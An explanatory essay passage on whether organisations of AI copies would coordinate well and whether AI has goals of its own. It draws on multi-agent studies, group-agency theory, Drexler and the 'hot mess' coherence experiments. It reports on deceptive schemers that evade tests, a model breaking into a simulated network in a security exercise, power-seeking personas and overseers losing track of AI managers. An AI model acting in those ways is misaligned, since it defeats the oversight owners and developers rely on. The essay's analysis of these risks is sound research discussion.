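Large organisations avoid this by having managers. If everyone except the head has one boss, 200,000 people need only 199,999 links. With ten reports for each manager, there are six layers below the head, and about 20,000 of the people are managers. But information then has to pass through several people. If 95% of what matters survives each link, the head learns about 74% of what a worker at the bottom knows, and a worker at the bottom of another branch learns only 54%.

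Some knowledge may never reach the head of an organisation. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against fellow economists who thought a planning board could run an economy. Hayek argued that much of what the board would need to know was local and constantly changing, such as which lorry was about to travel half empty, so the people on the spot should make the decisions.

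Information that arrives may still go unused, because nobody can attend to all of it. James March and Herbert Simon described this in 1958 as part of *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's attention, memory and ability to calculate. Waites (2026) explains in *Artificial Organisations* that organisations respond by dividing a problem into parts small enough for one person to handle.

Simon later illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers who are often interrupted while building watches of 1,000 parts. The first has to start the whole watch again after every interruption. The second builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them, so an interruption undoes only the unit in progress. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, the second watchmaker works about 4,000 times as fast.

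Finally, workers have interests of their own. The East India Company's employees neglected its business to make private fortunes, and this principal–agent problem exists in a milder form in every firm. A manager who wants promotion may hide bad news or ask for more staff than the work needs. Firms spend a lot on audits, bonuses and supervision to limit such behaviour.

### Why copies might avoid these losses

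The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people underestimate future AI because they picture one clever assistant and forget what many copies could do together. His *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. The company would need to train an excellent engineer only once. It could then copy that engineer, including the unwritten know-how that a human newcomer takes years to pick up, or copy a whole team that had worked well.

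It could also copy its chief executive. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's head, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies would have no careers to protect, so Patel expects no principal–agent problem inside the firm. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. The copies might send back summaries, share the internal representations they compute with, or even change the central model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

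If this worked, much less information would be lost between layers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *AI 2027* calculates that each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. By June 2027 in the scenario, the copies form a "giant corporation of AIs" with subdivisions and managers, which has advantages over human corporations because the AIs can be copied and merged.

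Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show with a simple model why such abilities might favour central control. A headquarters can either own the assets of *N* branches or leave them to local managers, and it can process information from only *K* branches. Coordination makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable. A manager working without headquarters would get a fraction α of the uncoordinated value of that effort. If the branches are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

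λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only ten branches, λ has to exceed about 12 to meet this condition. If it can follow all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2. An AI could raise *K*, the number of branches headquarters can follow, by reading more. It could also turn some of the local knowledge Hayek described into data that headquarters can use.

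Much simpler software has already done this in a small way. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. These were routine decisions, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare situations, legal requirements and delays in communication could still favour local control.

### What copying does not fix

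Patel is only "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In *AI 2027*, copies have to be trained to work together effectively. Large organisations made from copies of an earlier model are "not very effective", so the company trains its next model on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together. The company also keeps human engineers to manage the copies. Even in June 2027, removing the human researchers would slow research by half.

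Copies share their training but not what they learn afterwards. One copy may read a customer's complaint while another finds the fault that caused it. Each copy can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put this limit at between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages in 2025. If 200,000 copies each wrote one page a day, no copy could keep up with what the others had written. Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge would then reappear inside the datacentre, because something would have to decide which facts to pass on.

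Merging might solve this, but *AI 2027* judged in 2025 that no leading company had yet given its main models the internal form of memory it describes. Patel also suggests that copies may do better to keep communicating in tokens, because having to compress a thought can turn it into a useful insight.

Copies may also share blind spots. Suppose that a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. Three independent reviewers will all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies that always make the same mistakes will miss it 20% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere between, because they can have different instructions and there is some randomness in what they write. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for a group of agents that appears to debate while all its members lean on the same evidence and make the same errors.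 (An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

Discussion can even make a group's answers worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that checking every agent separately is not enough, because agents that each work as designed can still fail as a group.

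Copies can also receive conflicting instructions. A copy told to cut costs and a copy told to make a service more reliable may obstruct each other as two departments do, even though neither has career ambitions. Coordination is harder if the copies work for different customers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve separate principals and hold private information. Some of these failures, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability a task requires, have no counterpart in teams with a shared workspace.

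### Experiments with teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,642 records of AI agents working in teams on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams ran on seven software frameworks, mostly with models from the GPT-4 and Claude families. Six experts studied about 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then used a language model to check the rest for these failures. Depending on the framework, the teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

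About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system. For example, agents repeated steps or didn't recognise that they had finished. Another 32% came from problems between agents or from mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, and 24% came from poor checking. In one case, an agent did not tell its supervisor what form a username had to take, the supervisor did not ask, and they repeatedly failed to log in.

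One of the systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive. Cemri and colleagues found that another agent sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. With the same underlying model, clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a check against the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6. So organisation mattered for these teams, but the models were much weaker than today's. The failure rates also don't show whether one agent working alone would have done better.

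Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, and gave a single agent the same computing budget as a team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. *Centralised* teams had a coordinating agent, *decentralised* teams debated, and *hybrid* teams had a coordinator but could also talk among themselves.

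| Task | Success of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
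| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the differences between tasks are more informative. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads a company's filings, but making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

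Teams also tended to help only when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. As models improve, a single agent will pass that threshold on more of today's tasks, so teams will help with fewer of them. But people will presumably then give AI harder tasks, on which teams may help again.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The researchers also measured the proportion of tasks that failed, which teams increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

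These results are weak evidence about how 200,000 copies would work together. The largest team had nine agents, and each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens, or a few pages of text. The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but a company that runs more copies usually adds computing power too. On the fitted curve, going from three agents to six multiplies the number of exchanges by about 2.9. Nobody knows whether that growth would continue in a group large enough to need managers.

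In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on building web applications such as an online shop. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, while total use kept rising as teams grew. This does not show that eight is the best team size, because token use does not account for the quality of the software. Wu and colleagues also tested the "surgical team" that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists work through a coordinator and seldom contact one another. It matched other systems in quality and cost but took longer.

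Organisations use structure to save time and to get reliable work from unreliable people. Waites tried this with a system in which one agent drafts a document, another checks it against the sources, and a critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The critic has no access to the source files, whereas a human reviewer might break a rule against looking at them.

Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Successful projects took an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. When Waites set an impossible task, the system at first made things up, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives. These results are good evidence that copies in different roles can catch some of one another's mistakes. They don't reliably show how many mistakes the copies miss, because Waites ran no controlled comparison and used only one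 family of models. The system also wrote the paper, under his direction.

Liu proposes that a group of agents is a "partial organizational analogue". Like people in a firm, agents divide up work, develop routines and pass information across boundaries, but they lack the motives, trust, professional identity and moral responsibility that hold a human organisation together. In Hesse's terms, the need to divide and coordinate work belongs to the positive analogy and the social ties to the negative analogy. A structure that works for people may therefore fail for agents. For example, a committee of similar agents may only paraphrase one another instead of combining different experiences as a human committee can.

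Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation. Compared with a single agent, a debating committee lowered the chance of success by 24 percentage points, while a shared "blackboard", where agents record evidence and the state of the work, raised it by 19.5 points. These results partly reflect the assumptions built into the simulation, and a small test with commercial models was less favourable to teams. A single agent and a blackboard team both succeeded in all 12 of their runs. The team's work was slightly better, but it scored 45 for efficiency, against the single agent's 81. Because one agent could already complete these tasks, the test could not show what a team might add on harder ones.

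### An enormous proof

A team of agents has since completed a project far too large for one agent. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days in August 2026, although mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof has no gaps.

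The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Fewer than 3% went unused, which suggests that the agents wasted little effort, though the count leaves out failed attempts. They worked through a platform called Prove2Me, which resembles Liu's blackboard. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the platform, explains that it keeps a single tree of mathematical statements and tracks which theorems depend on which. This lets agents and people work on different parts in parallel.

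The project shows that dozens of agents can build something enormous without having to exchange an unmanageable number of messages, but Lean removes many of the usual coordination problems. An agent can use another's theorem by reading only its statement, so very little information has to pass between them. Lean rejects a proof that contains a mistake, even if every copy of the model would have overlooked it. And if an agent fails halfway through a task, the theorems it has already proved remain proved, like the second watchmaker's finished units.

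Few other kinds of work have such a reliable check. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed its agents' checks, such as whether the code compiled, but did not follow the rules of chess. Even Lean cannot check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend, so agents could correctly prove the wrong theorem. That risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement is short and anyone who reads Lean can check it. The risk is larger for a theorem whose statement needs many new definitions, because people have to judge whether those are right.

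The agents also began with a proof that mathematicians had already published, which supplied much of the plan for dividing up the work. Deciding how to divide a problem is often one of the hardest parts of managing a large project. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem says that we learn a great deal from the result about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

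Still, the agents had to work out much that the plan left out, because published proofs skip steps and rely on earlier results, most of which nobody had yet put into Lean. People could not have closely supervised more than a million new lines a day, so the agents and the platform must have handled most of the daily coordination.

A company can use partial substitutes for Lean, such as software tests. For the firm as a whole, Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which in a market is profit and loss. Profits are a much slower and cruder check than Lean. An automated firm could pursue a bad strategy for years before the effects showed in its profits, and if all its managers were copies of one AI, they might all make the same mistake.

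Shareholders would find it hard to notice the mistake sooner. Patel expects the principal–agent problem between the firm's owners and its AI managers to get worse, because the managers would know almost everything about the business and the owners would know no more than they do now. In *AI 2027*, the company's own staff are in a similar position by September 2027, when they can barely follow what the copies are doing and have become something like a board of directors. No tool can check a company's strategy the way Lean can confirm the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

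## Does an institution have goals of its own, and would such an AI?

An automated firm could run smoothly and still leave its shareholders unsure what it was trying to achieve. People readily say that institutions want things, for example that an intelligence agency wants a bigger budget or that Google wants people to keep searching. Such a sentence may be shorthand for what the people in charge want, or just a convenient way to predict what the institution will do. Or it may mean that the institution has a goal of its own, which would survive if everyone in charge were replaced.

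Whether an AI has goals of its own matters when people say that it "wants" power. If they mean that its owner wants power, the danger comes from the owner. An AI that took over the world against everyone's wishes, including its owner's, would need a goal of its own, or at least need to behave as if it had one.

### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out a theory of such goals in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A *group agent* is a group organised so that it holds beliefs and goals and acts on them as a unit. Ten years later List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applied the theory to AI. He gives three conditions that any agent has to meet:

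- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. So does a firm with a sales forecast, a profit target and staff who carry out its plans. Workers on strike act together and may share an aim, but in List's view they don't form a group agent, because the agency remains with the individual workers.

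A sceptic can object that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" only describes Microsoft's managers. In reply, List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as a profit-maximiser, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If the best explanations depend on a property, he says, we have a provisional reason to think it is real, as we do with gravity. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly, as long as the group as a whole still behaves like one.

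This argument is only as strong as the explanations it relies on. The American analysts who expected no Soviet missiles in Cuba had treated the Soviet Union as a sensible agent. Their mistake shows that knowing a state has goals is of little use to someone who is wrong about what those goals are. It doesn't refute List, since an agent may take risks that others think foolish.

### The discursive dilemma

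Voting gives a better reason to think a group's views can differ from its members'. Suppose three intelligence officers have to judge two propositions. P is that a rival state is building a missile, and Q is that the missile could reach the capital. Their agency will warn the president only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
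| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every officer is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

The agency could vote only on P and on Q, then deduce from the results whether "P and Q" is true. It would then warn the president, although two of its three officers think there is nothing to warn about. If it instead voted only on "P and Q", it would stay silent but couldn't explain why, because most of its officers accept each part.

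List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this problem if it settles each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone and treats all members and all propositions alike. Under any such rule, some combination of votes will leave the group inconsistent or without an answer, even though each member's votes are consistent. To hold consistent views on every question, a group must either let one member decide everything or sometimes overrule what its members think about a particular question.

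With three premises, a group can even accept something that all its members reject. Suppose A rejects only P, B rejects only Q and C rejects only a third proposition, R. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group accepts all three together, though every member thinks one of them is false. The votes and the rule fully determine this group view, but nobody could discover it by asking each member whether all three propositions are true.

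Copies of an AI that have read different documents can disagree, much as officers do. A company that put each question to three copies and took the majority answer could therefore get the same contradiction as the agency. The dilemma could not arise if the copies always agreed, because the group's view would then be each copy's view. When they can disagree, the company can't learn everything about the group by testing one copy, because the rule that combines the copies' answers also affects what the group does.

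### How far group agents resemble AI

List thinks the resemblance is so close that a group agent is itself a kind of AI, one that runs on social hardware instead of electronic hardware. Both combine information from many sources and have to revise their beliefs when new information arrives. Both also pass a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if treating it as one is a useful way to predict what it does. Asking what it wants is a good way to predict a chess program, but not a volcano. List takes passing this test as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks that being an agent just means passing it.

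Institutions are a poor guide to AI because they are made up of people, whereas people only build and operate an AI. A firm can act only if some of its members do, and any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI may need little human input once someone has started it, so List suggests that it could become more autonomous than any group agent.

List's three conditions are also easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, a target and wheels arguably satisfies them, though he would probably call it an advanced tool. Showing that an AI is an agent therefore doesn't show that its goals are broad or lasting, which is what people who fear a takeover have in mind.

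### Would a capable AI act as one agent?

Some researchers think that broad, lasting goals come with capability. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI that can do long tasks will want things in a behaviourist sense, meaning that it will act as though it wants them, whatever it may feel. Someone who builds a factory runs into obstacles they didn't plan for. To succeed anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle and find another way to reach the same end. Even a chess program can't choose all its moves before the game, and has to look at the board again after every reply.

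Soares adds that the AI need not want the particular thing its developers trained it to achieve. If he is right, developers could end up with a system that is very good at overcoming obstacles to a goal they never intended.

Another argument is that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. Anyone who offers it the right trades can bring it back to where it started, three dollars poorer. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Voters can have circular preferences as a group even when no individual voter does, so an AI may be able to correct this flaw in itself more easily than a parliament could.

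Both arguments are good, but they don't establish that an AI would have a single lasting goal. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved as Soares describes while breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. That doesn't mean it had the same goal in its next task, or that copies doing other work shared that goal.

The argument from consistency also leaves out the effort of becoming consistent. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a clever system might gain more by getting on with its work than by sorting out its preferences. People often learn and become more capable while still taking up new projects that have little to do with their old ones.

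Amodei rejects the assumption that an AI must have one narrow goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their training text. Later training seems to select among these more than it installs a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

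But he does not find this entirely comforting, because a model might have a power-hungry persona, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they would do with the power. He also says that as models improve, they become more coherent over long periods, because longer tasks require it. His account fits what researchers have seen in models so far, but it is less reassuring about future models, which may spend much more of their training on long tasks.

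### Services without a common will

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks much of this debate starts from the wrong picture of very advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that it could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular kind of job. One of those jobs would be developing new services. AI could then improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself, because the improvement would happen in research and development, as it does now.

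In one of Drexler's examples, a system could translate better than any human and know a great deal about the world, yet have no aim beyond producing a good translation of the text it is given. People would split the design of a building into smaller tasks, such as proposing designs and checking them, and choose among the results. Drexler allows for agents too, but as one product among many.

This resembles a well-run institution more than a mind. The people who process a hospital's invoices don't need a view on medicine, and they stop when the invoices are done. Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent, which the three intelligence officers illustrate on a small scale. He thinks people could have AI systems check one another, because collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

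*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* stresses that Drexler considers agents possible but unnecessary for AI to transform the world. In his 2023 update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, he accepts that agents pose dangers and expects that dangerous ones could emerge easily, "perhaps unavoidably". His later essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces our intuitions about intelligence to evolution, which produced every intelligence we knew before AI. Animals that didn't try to survive left few descendants, but developers can build a translation system without selecting for resistance to being switched off.

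The main reply is that competition favours agents. Someone who wants to get rich would pay more for an AI that can go and make money than for a hundred services that need directing. A firm that waits for people to approve each step may also lose to one that doesn't. Drexler answers that speed matters most in carrying out a plan, while strategy is chosen less often and the quality of the choice matters more. People with excellent AI advice could therefore keep choosing the strategy themselves without falling far behind, and senior managers will want to do so. This is plausible for a firm that revises its strategy once a year, but less convincing for a war or a financial panic, when the strategy may have to change within minutes.

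Drexler's picture has another weakness. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* notes that his report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, but they instead built general models that can do thousands of different jobs. A system trained only to translate cannot break into a bank, but a general model asked to translate may be able to. The limits on what it does then come from its instructions and its access to tools, not from its abilities.

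People can still organise general models as Drexler recommends. Each of the Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a bounded job, even though the model behind it could do many others. That project is good evidence that very ambitious work doesn't require a common will. But it worked because mathematicians had already supplied the goal and much of the plan. An owner who told the agents only to "make money" would get a very different organisation.

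### Are large models more like markets?

A third view is that a large model is not an agent at all. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A *social technology* is an arrangement, such as a market or a bureaucracy, that processes information so that many people can coordinate.

A price is the simplest example. A manufacturer who sees that tin has become more expensive will use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a new use for tin. The price leaves out nearly everything about the tin trade but keeps what the manufacturer needs. A large model summarises human writing in a similar way. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application, they are drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated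 the model's answers during training.

Farrell and colleagues think we mistake such systems for agents because we understand the world through stories, and stories have characters. They see chatbots as successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that nations, bureaucracies and even markets have no intentions, though people have long treated them as if they did.

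This contradicts List, who thinks that states and firms really do have goals. The two sides are partly talking about different institutions. List doesn't claim that a market wants anything, and a market, unlike a firm, has no directors, budget or plan. A bureaucracy is somewhere in between, since it may pursue a policy or just apply its rules to each case. So "an AI is like an institution" could mean that the AI has goals or that it has none, depending on which institution the writer has in mind.

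One part of this view has held up poorly. In early 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. Models now finish many long tasks unaided, changing their approach when something fails. During such a task, they meet all three of List's conditions. Farrell and colleagues did allow that a future artificial system might have such abilities, but they thought it was a long way off.

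The comparison with markets is still important because a model doesn't always act as an agent. A trained model that nobody is running has no projects and is more like a library. It becomes an agent when somebody gives it a task, tools and some way to keep track of its progress. Meanwhile, millions of other people may consult the same model for recipes and legal advice, and its combined effect on them may be more like that of print than that of an agent.

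### What people judged in 2023

Few people have tried to measure whether more intelligent things have more consistent goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, made an early attempt with a survey. He proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour fits any single goal.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning and did not tell them his hypothesis. Some of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described in several ways, including how well the pursuit of a single fixed goal would explain the thing's behaviour.

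The more intelligent one group ranked something, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and human organisations. The second group also ranked AI models as much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The result for organisations is plausible. A commenter on the later research thinks that Google is less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. But the survey measured opinions, and the six people who ranked coherence often disagreed. One participant ranked every organisation as more intelligent than any individual simply because organisations consist of people. Sohl-Dickstein himself called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for its result, that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones but look more confused because they are cleverer and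 we understand less of what they do.

He also pointed out that something could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its aims. In his rough formula, a thing's effectiveness is its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 30%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30.

### Experiments on AI errors

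Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the idea on AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as it would if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal. *Variance* is the part that changes. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and *error-incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from variance.

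Suppose, for example, that the model writes a program 30 times and each attempt must pass one test. If a share *p* of the attempts pass, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Attempts passed | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

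With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so the less often a model fails, the more "incoherent" it is rated, and a model that always fails is rated perfectly "coherent".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

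Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors in longer-than-usual attempts were much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. The odd behaviour of the measure doesn't explain the trend either, because models generally did worse on longer tasks, and a lower pass rate on a single test would lower the incoherence figure.

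The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but stayed about as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

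Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a system with tiny errors of both kinds could count as almost entirely incoherent and yet be competent enough to dominate humanity. The post also notes that in another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models made less incoherent errors in four of five groups of questions. The small models in the imitation experiment went wrong because they lacked ability, so their failure is weak evidence of what a capable model would try to do.

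Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this, and clarified in a revised summary that they measured the make-up of errors and that the relationship with model size is inconsistent. They still defend extrapolating from such experiments, because measurements on small models have often predicted how large ones behave. They also point out that AI companies train models to make fewer errors but do little to influence whether the remaining errors are systematic.

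Their disagreement about "deceptive schemers", AIs that hide their real goals, is harder to settle. The post criticizes the paper for ruling them out by assumption. The researchers reply that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is true only if the experiment includes a situation in which the schemer acts, since one that behaved perfectly during tests would make no errors to measure.

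Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI trained towards the wrong objective would be reliable and still dangerous if it achieved that objective perfectly. They expect bias of this kind to dominate as models improve. Their experiments are therefore fair evidence against assuming that every AI failure reveals a hidden purpose, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, especially as the models tested date from the summer of 2025 and today's are far more capable.

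They also don't contradict Amodei's claim that coherence over long tasks is increasing. A newer model may finish a ten-hour task that an older one couldn't, and still make errors that vary more on long tasks than on short ones.

Organising copies of an AI could also make its behaviour more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01. A committee of copies would then be more reliable than a single copy, including in pursuing a bad goal if the copies shared one. The method works less well for actions in the world, because actions such as launching a missile can't be averaged.

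### Harm without a unified goal

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein suggested that if intelligent systems are incoherent, we should worry less about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* replied that this follows only if a less coherent agent can't harm a more coherent one. But it can, since people have more conflicting aims than ants and still build roads over anthills. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

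Institutions have often done great harm that none of their members intended. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to another post. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, although captains had asked the company for one. An inquiry found that a "disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

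The ferry company was a group agent with an ordinary goal, to run ferries at a profit. The financial crisis of 2008 had no single agent behind it. Farrell and colleagues attribute it partly to central banks, which had reduced the economy to a few key statistics and paid little attention to the housing market. Millions of people also contributed to it, each trying to buy a house or earn a bonus.

Such cases make it hard to decide who is responsible, and nobody was convicted over the ferry. List describes a "responsibility gap", in which an organisation or machine does something a person would be to blame for, but no person involved deserves all of the blame. For AI, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can reason morally or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*,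 argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous and that there are other ways to check an AI's quality.

People who compare an AI to an intelligence agency tend to look for a secret plan. That is worth doing, because a capable AI with a lasting goal of its own would be extremely dangerous. But the ferry company needed a light on the bridge even though it had no plan to drown passengers. Thousands of AI copies with separate tasks could likewise cause a disaster that none of them intended, so their developers would need to look for missing checks between the copies as well as bad intentions within them.

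## If companies are already superintelligent, is AI a new danger?

The company that owned the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could do things that none of its employees could do alone, such as keep a fleet of ferries running day and night. Some writers go further and call companies superintelligent. If they are right, people have lived with superintelligence for centuries, and AI is only the newest kind. A blog post from 2013 puts the claim in its title, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. (The singularity is a hypothetical time when machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control.)

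### What people conclude from the claim

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks there is very little risk of robots taking over the world. But in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argues that we already share the world with artificial agents, including companies, governments, unions and churches. He points out that even a founder doesn't control a large company, since Apple got rid of Steve Jobs in 1985.

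Kuipers compares our possible future under these agents to that of chickens and dairy cows, which face "subjugation" but not extinction. He thinks we can avoid this if companies accept responsibilities as well as rights. He reads American law as allowing directors to consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests. On that reading, directors who pursue only profit do so by choice.

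*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (Benthall, 2012) applies the usual worry about self-improving AI to organisations, counting an organisation's computers as part of it. Sebastian Benthall argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any person and make themselves more so by buying computers and paying for AI research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, had told him that organisations are rarely the best at things like composing music, and that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that its computers can fill a warehouse too.

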